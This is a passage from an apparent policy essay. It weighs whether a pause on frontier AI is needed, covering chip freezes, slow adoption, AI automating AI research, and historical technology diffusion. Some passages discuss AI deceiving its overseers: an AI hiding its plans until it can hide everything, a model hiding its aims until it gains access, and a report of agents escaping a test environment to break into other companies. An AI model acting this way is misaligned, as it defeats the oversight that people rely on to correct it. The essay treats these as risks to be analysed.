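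Much of the disagreement about stored chips is therefore about how dangerous AI is without a pause. The AI Futures Project expects humans to lose control if the race continues, so it can accept a large stockpile of chips. The disagreement also depends on whether software progress alone can drive an intelligence explosion. One objection is that many algorithmic improvements work well only at large scale. Davidson thinks this has only a small effect, given how companies probably measure their progress, and he wants them to publish data that would settle the point.

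### Freezing the hardware instead

Davidson instead proposes banning the building of new chip factories and data centers and letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. The stock of chips would stop growing, so it would be less dangerous if the deal broke down, and anyone who broke it would gain less.

The main drawback is that progress through software is probably less safe than progress through chips. Without more computing power, developers would have more reason to adopt neuralese. Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align systems that use it eventually, and that more readable models could help.

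A secret project can also steal an algorithm more easily than a data center. Better security would make theft harder. Davidson suggests favoring algorithms that work only with huge amounts of computing power, or designing software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware.

A hardware freeze would also slow software progress somewhat, which makes it more likely that overall progress under a freeze would be slow. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that some innovations require large training runs to develop. Others, such as better ways of splitting work among chips, need little total computation but many chips for testing.

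Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans toward starting with software because it is easier to reverse. If neuralese turned out to be impossible to align, governments could permit more chips, though building them would take a while. If governments started with chips and then found they couldn't reliably monitor or destroy them, they would have to persuade owners to give up enormously valuable property.

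This argument is fairly convincing because it depends on how hard each mistake would be to undo, not on a guess about which is more likely.

One commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement goes further and proposes destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and lithography machines that make the most advanced ones. If the deal then collapsed, the commenter expects countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train cutting-edge AI again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. The commenter also doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, because they would have to judge endless ambiguous research papers. Chips and factories, by contrast, are physical objects that governments can find and count.

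One of the scenario's authors replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make secret projects more valuable. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage in a world full of data centers, but if the world had dismantled them, it could put its owner within a few years of automating AI research. The commenter answers that spies would probably discover the project and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

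A hardware freeze would also limit how fast people could work through the deployment backlog. Companies could move chips from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean propose, but only once. After that, a hospital that wanted to run more AI would need either to outbid another customer for existing chips or to find software that did the same work on fewer.

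## The view that slow adoption makes a pause unnecessary

People who think a pause would sacrifice little and people who fear how it would end mostly agree that society would benefit from more time to prepare for stronger AI. A third group thinks society already has that time. They argue that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, and that its use spreads slowly no matter how fast the models improve.

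Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Despite the title, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they compare it to electricity and the internet. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that a sudden advance in a laboratory would suddenly transform the economy.

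### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making products, and adopting them. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. The large language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and in the later adaptation stage, software becomes highly personalized.

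Each stage has its own limit on speed. Progress in methods can be slow because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and because new methods may need more computing power than anyone can afford. This limit is probably the weakest, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their conclusion would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

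Products develop more slowly than models because a model that can do a task often can't do it reliably. AlphaZero, a board-game AI, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each version on real roads and could expand the tests only as quickly as safety allowed. Organizations also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which AI has to learn on the job, sometimes separately in each firm.

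Adoption is slower still, because people have to change their habits and organizations their procedures. A 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, points out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. It also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This suggests that some barriers to adoption are only awkward menus, which a company can fix very quickly.

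They conclude from this that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development" and should focus on how AI is used.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The same reasoning applies to many AI accidents. An organization usually tries a system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything critical. In the authors' example, someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down long before anyone gives such a system real power.

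Slow adoption offers less protection against an AI that behaves well only until it gains power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by testing models, examining their internals and monitoring them in use. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, by which they mean that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

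They prefer a policy of building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The policy includes early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, stronger cybersecurity and better technical expertise in government. They reject nonproliferation, which restricts who may build or obtain powerful models, because it concentrates power in a few companies and relies on a single barrier that may fail.

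That objection applies only partly to a training pause. A pause that binds every developer doesn't restrict powerful models to a select few, though it may preserve the leading developers' advantage. Governments would still have to control who trains which models to enforce the pause, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of control.

### Two economists

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, makes a similar forecast based on history. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology, he argues that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a large effect because users had to reorganize their work around them. He admits he believed the hype the first time, and he expects the present boom to end like the earlier ones.

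Hanson wants policies that don't depend on a detailed forecast. Governments could arrange insurance against many people losing their jobs at once, and impose extra legal liability on developers whose work comes close to self-improving AI. He would watch GDP growth and workforce participation for signs that he is wrong. Those figures would show an economic transformation, but they would give very late warning of a dangerous model that few people had used.

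Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, looks instead at the parts of the economy that AI doesn't speed up. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the US drug regulator may still approve drugs at the old rate. Inefficient sectors such as government also tend to become a larger share of the economy as the rest improves, and they won't adopt AI quickly or well. Cowen, an economist who is optimistic about AI, adds that some teams do only as well as their weakest member, who will soon be a human.

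He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the economy will be about 16% larger after 30 years than it would have been otherwise. This is a large gain, though hardly anyone would notice it from one year to the next.

Neither economist is writing about a pause here, and the same bottlenecks are also a reason to think a pause would sacrifice little. But slow adoption makes a pause unnecessary only if the dangers of AI also can't arise until it is adopted.

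### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their thesis through a year of rapid progress, but they now emphasize its main exception more. In their 2025 guide, they argued that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI. They conceded only in a footnote that the thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself recursively.

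By July 2026, the main claim included the exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He said he takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

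In November, Kapoor and Narayanan founded a research organization with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and their first research question is how to measure progress toward self-improvement. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, and they see a widening gap between such open-ended work and tasks whose results are easy to verify. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month is consistent with their view, since a proof can be checked line by line, but it also shows how much AI can achieve on easily verified tasks.

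In AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes the thesis more broadly, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. He treats self-improvement as central. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he mostly doesn't address their argument, since they think external obstacles would remain even if AI could improve itself. Their "unless and until" qualification has since narrowed the disagreement slightly.

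Kapoor and colleagues are less opposed to slowing down than this section's title suggests. They criticize people who rely mainly on slowing capabilities to keep society safe, and they object when preserving the status quo becomes an end in itself. But they say that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

They also want to remove some of the obstacles that give society time. They ask how drug testing could become faster, and they oppose bans on AI legal advice. They would presumably say that reformers can drop only the rules that protect nobody. That's reasonable, but it means that how much time society has depends partly on policy. If reforms speed up adoption and protection doesn't keep pace, the case for a pause gets stronger.

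### The view from the adoption business

Some opponents of pacing earn their living by getting companies to use AI. One is Ravi Kumar S, chief executive of Cognizant, who published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) in Time in September. Cognizant runs and modernizes computer systems for other companies. It has 350,000 employees and annual revenue of $20 billion, according to *The $6 trillion reinvention* (Kumar and Roberts, 2026). Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025) reports in *Cognizant's CEO on staying ahead of the tech jobs 'tsunami'* that Kumar expects AI to open up the company's largest market yet, as clients seek help fitting it into their operations.

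Kumar has good reason to know how slowly firms adopt AI. He told an industry meeting that about a trillion dollars had gone into AI infrastructure but that the shift to value for businesses had not happened fast enough, according to HFS Research's *NY Spring Summit 2026 Day 2 Transcript* (2026). Cognizant's *Bridging the AI velocity gap* (2025) describes two clocks, a fast one for models and hardware and a slow one for their spread inside companies.

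The two clocks are a poor argument against pacing. Cognizant itself observes that the frontier moves every six to 12 months, which shortens the time investments have to pay for themselves. Slower frontier development would give its clients longer to recover their money. It is also unclear whether a pause would help or hurt Cognizant financially. It could sell years of work on existing models during a pause, but new models also give clients a reason to hire it again.

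### A few users can do the damage

Suppose 200 people in a country want to shut down a hospital's computers and lack only the skill. If a new model gives them that skill, it makes no difference to the hospital whether 5% or 50% of the country's firms use AI. Slow adoption may even make things worse, because the attackers can start on the day they get the model, while the hospital needs a budget, trained staff and internal approval before it can use the same model to find its own weaknesses.

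Derek Thompson accepts in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is changing the labor market slowly, but thinks its cyber and biological risks may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt anything, but say their case on misuse has always rested on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how resilient society is.

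This is a big concession in the debate over a pause. Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to changes in work, but it doesn't help a hospital prepare for an attack. Anyone who argues that a pause is unnecessary as protection against misuse therefore needs a reason other than slow adoption.

Kapoor and Narayanan have other reasons besides slow adoption. An attack usually takes more than a model. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders have made them a core part of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions are not painless. They note that 15-year-olds brought down major websites when the internet was young, and they think schools, hospitals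 and power grids are at real risk now.

They also argue that restrictions can delay attackers by only a few months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are just months behind the best closed ones. This is a strong argument against a long release pause. If open-weight models are six months behind and a company withholds its new model for a year, attackers will have an equivalent after six months.

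This argument is much weaker against a training pause that binds everyone. Open models would catch up with the frontier and stop there, so defenders would have the whole pause to prepare for the next step. But such a pause would have to be worldwide, and Kapoor and Narayanan would expect enforcing it to require ever more control over research.

They accept that even a short delay can be useful, because good pre-release testing could give defenders time to prepare. But they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, with no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. Without work on resilience, neither slow adoption nor a pause will do much to protect an undefended hospital.

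### Fast adoption in the wrong places

An economy could adopt AI slowly on average and still adopt it quickly in the few places where a failure would be disastrous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that dangerous sectors usually have the strictest rules, which apply whether or not a company uses AI. They cite aviation, where regulators have held AI to existing safety standards, and self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its license, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and the more cautious Waymo pulled ahead.

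Medicine seems to fit this pattern too. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing their dictated notes. According to the guide, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that a high adoption rate can consist mostly of low-risk uses.

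Cars are a favorable example, though, because a crash is visible and it is clear whose car it was. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as the opposite case. Its recommendation algorithms spread widely, their harms were hard to trace, and regulators were slow to act. AI in critical infrastructure could resemble either. A power company may ban AI from its control room and still install software that AI wrote. If that software fails two years later, it may take a long investigation to find out why.

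Competition will also push against caution. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) places Narayanan and Kapoor among "the patient" and notes that top professionals in fields such as law often cost more than $1,000 an hour, which gives employers an immense incentive to use AI wherever they can. Safety rules can withstand this pressure only while governments enforce them.

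Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, since the country that builds an unsafe power station suffers most from an accident. This difference is a good reason to expect caution with civilian AI and not to rely on it with military AI.

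Adoption is also fast in AI research. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that their community was the first to face the question of how to adapt, in both software engineering and research. An AI company does not need approval from a body like a hospital board or an aviation regulator to use a new model to build the next one.

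## The view that the main danger arises before models are widely used

Some people think the largest risk from AI doesn't depend on how widely the rest of the economy has adopted it. They worry about loss of control, in which a highly capable AI pursues aims its developers never intended and the developers can't stop it. This could happen while a company is still training a model or using it only in-house, and AI has spread very fast within at least one AI company.

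Their argument has four steps:

1. AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI.
2. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so several generations arrive in quick succession.
3. Hospitals, banks and tax offices can't adopt new models at that pace, so the rest of the economy has barely changed.
4. One of these models is capable enough to escape control, and its developers don't yet know how to make it safe.

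Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the third step, but they find it reassuring. In this argument it is alarming, because people outside the company would notice very little before the fourth step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also supports the third step, arguing that even AI that built its own successors would not immediately change how industry or markets work. For example, however intelligent an AI is, it cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

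### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The argument depends partly on whether large economic effects must come before dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected AI to arrive as gradually as farming and industry had.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later made a more precise case for gradual change. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a normal rate of about 3%, so economic statistics would give years of warning. Yudkowsky answered him in a long online exchange in September 2021, with the main forecast that growth would stay around 5% a year until AI abruptly killed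 everyone.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. Companies try hard to make AI useful, so the slightly worse one should already transform the economy. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI gets steadily better at AI research. When it takes over from human researchers, it should work at roughly their pace, because if it could work much faster, it would have taken over earlier.

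Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can have nearly all of a later system's parts but almost none of its impact. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano thought this a poor precedent because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky also argued that regulation would limit the impact of early systems. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. He added that an AI that could hide most but not all of its plans would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, so there might be no smaller disaster to serve as a warning.

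The regulatory argument has held up well. Models have become far more capable since 2021, while most organizations still use little of what they can do. The chimpanzee argument has held up less well so far, because AI has improved fairly steadily. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best models could complete software tasks that take a person four minutes. A year later they could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, tasks that take 12 hours.

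The two were also closer than their forecasts suggest. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the discussion afterwards, he added that if a fast takeoff happened, AI companies might make up only 1% of the economy at the time.

The AI Futures Project has since turned the argument into a sequence of milestones. Lifland describes an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and a more capable one that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Both milestones are defined by what AI could do, so a company could reach them before most office work had changed. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, also measures takeoff by capability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

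The AI Futures Project projects that, without government action, superintelligence will arrive in 2030, before Mollick expects offices to have adapted even to the models of early 2026. Lifland says his goal is to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. A ban on selling such AI would not achieve this, because developers could still build it.

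### How fast Anthropic adopted its own AI

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic. The company counted the lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude. It considers this count conservative because its tracking has gaps and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand.

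Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic had reasons to want a high number, since it sells Claude to programmers and was preparing to sell shares. But false statements in such a filing can get a company into legal trouble, so the figure is probably right, at least as Anthropic defines it.

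The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. For the third quarter, the company reported more than 45 times the 2024 level, though it may not have counted in exactly the same way. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) mistakenly presents this as a 45-fold rise in productivity. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, likewise argues that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research.

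A better measure for the first step is the share of research that AI leads. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI but did the measuring itself, with ratings from its own models, and published the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A model that overrates AI's contribution would inflate the figure, and outsiders can't easily check it.

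Other researchers have been slower to hand over work. In February and March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists, many of whom write code to analyze data. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents. A share of people isn't directly comparable with a share of code, but it seems very unlikely that Claude wrote 80% of social scientists' code that spring.

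AI companies are well placed to adopt AI. Their staff build the tools, can test much of the output by running it, and use models that nobody else has. They also use far more computing power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that they use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users.

### Does more code mean faster progress?

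The second step requires AI to speed up the arrival of stronger models, and that speedup is much harder to measure than code. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

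Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken at face value, these figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, in a company whose engineers contribute 45 times as much code.

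These estimates are mostly about tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't confirm METR's conclusions, even if they are right.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling in the pace of AI progress is much more significant than it sounds. Part of AI progress comes from more computing power for training, which AI researchers don't speed up. If overall progress still doubles, software must be improving two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, progress rises with the square root of labor, so a two- to threefold gain requires four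 to nine times the labor. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the labor required. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

Others give quite different estimates of how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. In April, Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's estimate at the time implied a factor of around 40. Because these estimates are so far apart, nobody can say with much confidence how much faster progress will become if AI speeds up researchers by another factor of ten.

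If the acceleration keeps feeding itself, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But people still make many of the research decisions. Anthropic picked 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and its model suggested a better next step 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. People also review the code, and Anthropic says this review has become a bottleneck.

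Faster research is not itself a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The evidence so far partly supports both sides of the 2021 exchange. Christiano expected AI progress to be perhaps twice as fast once AI did most of the research, and METR's estimate is close to that even though people still lead most of the work at Anthropic. But the economy is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If dangerous AI arrives by 2030, it will probably arrive without the economic warning Christiano predicted.

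Outsiders could easily miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warned that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

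### Customers pay for the chips

One objection is that companies need money to train dangerous models, and customers supply a lot of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. If a company's computing bill grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and its revenue grew eightfold, the share of the bill that revenue could cover would more than triple in a year.

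A rough calculation suggests how much adoption matters. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 19% of its computing power to serve customers. Customers would have to pay more than five times the cost of serving them to cover the whole computing bill. If they pay two and a half times that cost, revenue covers about 48% of the bill, and investors pay the rest.

Suppose half the customers leave but investors keep paying the same amount. The company loses 24% of its computing power, but the computing power available for research falls by only 18%, because there are fewer customers to serve. By Cotra's square-root rule, software progress slows by about 9%. If investors also halve their contribution, research loses half its computing power and software progress slows by about 29%. Training runs would also shrink, so the total slowdown would be larger.

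Frontier development depends only weakly on adoption over a few months, when chips and funding are already in place. It depends much more on adoption over several years, because investors need to believe that customers will come. Even then, heavy use in a few industries could pay for frontier development while most of the economy hardly used AI. Governments that encourage adoption may also help to finance the next models.

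### A model with nothing to control

Adoption also matters if a dangerous model needs access to physical infrastructure. An AI that escaped its developers could do little with a power station that still ran on manual controls, and it would need people or robots to maintain its chips. It would have far more infrastructure to use in an economy where AI already ran many factories.

This is a good objection to the claim that adoption never matters. It is weaker when applied to attacks on computers, because almost everything important was online long before companies adopted AI. For example, the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July broke into other companies without those companies having to deploy them.

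An AI company is also itself valuable infrastructure. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Reuters. Its screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. Many of the blocked decisions were probably harmless, but the volume of decisions gives some idea of how much the company already relies on automated checks.

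A model might also hide its aims until customers had given it more access. In that case, the danger would begin inside the company and grow with adoption. Anthropic raises the related possibility that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors. A flaw from one training run could then reach every customer of a later model.

### The price of a pause and the need for one

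Suppose a company trains the same model in two countries. Firms use AI for 5% of their work in one and 50% in the other. The company is about equally likely to lose control of the model during training in either country, but a pause may give up more benefits in the second because firms there can quickly use a better model. If the main danger comes before wide use, a deployment overhang affects how much a pause would give up but not whether one is needed. The need depends on how likely loss of control is and whether a pause would make it less likely. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible could reasonably reject even a pause that would give up very little.

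The view also affects which kind of pause makes sense. A release pause does nothing about the danger a model poses inside the company, and it keeps that model away from outside researchers who might find the problem. A training pause, a research compute cap or a waiting period would at least change what happens inside the company.

Amodei's proposals have moved in this direction. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of unsafe models. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use too, a power that Lifland also supports. An airplane is dangerous mainly once it flies, so aviation regulators can do most of their work before the first passengers board. If the chain of four steps is right, an AI regulator has to start work before the company finishes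 the model.

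## How long steam, electricity and computing took to spread

Much of the case for expecting slow AI adoption rests on history. Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect AI to spread over decades because earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people who think a pause would have little downside rely on this pattern too. The history is good evidence that people take a long time to reorganize their work, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a pause, because engineers kept improving steam engines, electrical equipment and computers while people were learning to use them.

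### From one engine to many motors

Electricity is the best-known case. In 1881, Thomas Edison's company broke ground in New York on the first commercial central power station in the United States, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. In 1899, electricity lit only about 3% of American homes and supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines. *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made these figures famous. Electricity supplied about half of factory power only around 1920, some forty years after Edison's company broke ground, and manufacturing productivity then surged.

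Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what manufacturers were doing in those forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and overhead belts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

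At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that drove the machines. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. This suited a mill that could bring in cheap power from a dam upriver, but it didn't change the inside of the factory. Small workshops often saved money by switching, but steam was still cheaper for large factories in 1891.

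During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric ran its works in Schenectady, New York, with 43 such motors. A manager could shut down one department while another worked overtime, and a breakdown stopped only one group. Factories typically used 20–25% less coal after the change. But fuel made up about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was worth less than 1% of total costs.

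The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on each machine and took down the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so parts didn't have to cross the building between steps. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, skylights let in daylight, and roofs could be lighter because they no longer held up tons of metal. At a technical meeting in 1901, engineers reported that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These engineers were enthusiasts, and some sold electrical equipment, but the national figures later rose too.

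Between 1899 and 1909, American manufacturers raised output by 58%, using 39% more hours of labor and 86% more capital. Between 1919 and 1929, they raised it by 64% with 5% fewer hours and 8% more capital. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) estimates that total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital combined) grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s, after three decades of growth below 1% a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

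### What held the factories back

A manufacturer with a working steam engine and a building full of shafts had little reason to scrap them, so the new layout spread mainly through new buildings. Many of these went up in the investment boom of the 1920s.

Manufacturers also lacked suitable machine tools, cheap outside power and know-how, which they couldn't supply for themselves. In 1901, toolmakers generally did not design machine tools to connect directly to a motor. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their products, but an engineer complained that year that the machines needed a complete redesign. In 1909, factories still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and most of that capacity switched to power from utilities only during the following decade. Know-how was scarce too, and in 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors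 and to do the engineering and installation for free.

Electricity explains only part of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that expensive labor pushed employers to reorganize just as electricity made it easier. Britain provides a partial test. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet British manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937.

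The British experience shows that a latecomer can adopt a mature technology quickly without getting a boom as large as America's. Ristuccia and Solomou go further, using the spread of electricity to dispute the general theory that such technologies must permanently raise productivity. This matters for AI because people often assume from the 1920s that the gains from a new technology will arrive after forty years.

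### Steam

Steam took even longer. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculates that steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850 and to 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, and most of it came from railways in both periods. Crafts puts the productivity lag at about 80 years, twice that of electricity. The published version (Crafts 2004) dates steam's peak contribution to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

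Steam spread slowly for different reasons than electricity. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned far less but needed better boilers, which textile mills could not get at a reasonable price until the 1840s. In 1830, steam had only just matched water power in Britain, at 160,000 horsepower each. In most parts of the United States, steam did not become the cheaper choice for manufacturers until the 1850s.

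In 1820 a water wheel was often a better machine than a steam engine, so a mill owner who kept one was not necessarily slow or timid. Most of those 80 years went into making steam engines worth buying, and comparatively little into persuading people to use them once they were good enough.

### Computers

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, describes how this offhand remark became the leading economic puzzle of the late twentieth century. He argued that computers were about as far along as electricity had been in 1900. They provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990.

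Growth in American output per hour, outside farming and government, eventually rose, from 1.36% a year between 1974 and 1990 to 1.54% between 1991 and 1995 and 2.43% between 1996 and 2001. Crafts reports a breakdown in which computers, software and telecommunications equipment contributed 0.68 points of growth in 1974–90 and 1.79 points after 1995, an increase large enough to account for the entire acceleration.

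Some economists doubted that using computers had achieved so much. CFA Institute's *Does the New Economy Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past* (2001), a summary of a paper by the economist Robert Gordon, reports that growth had sped up even after adjusting for the business cycle. But Gordon traced much of the gain to heavy investment in technology and to the factories that made computers and other durable goods. On this reading, the industry had improved more at making computers than its customers had at using them.

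The productivity lag for computers also depends on where one starts counting. The lag is about 25 years if counted from the first microprocessors of the early 1970s, and about 45 if counted from the first commercial computers of the early 1950s. The starting point for AI is also unclear, since one could reasonably count from ChatGPT in 2022 or from the first agents that could do a day's work.

### The productivity J-curve

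Official statistics can make the productivity gains from a new technology seem to take longer to arrive than they do. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs.

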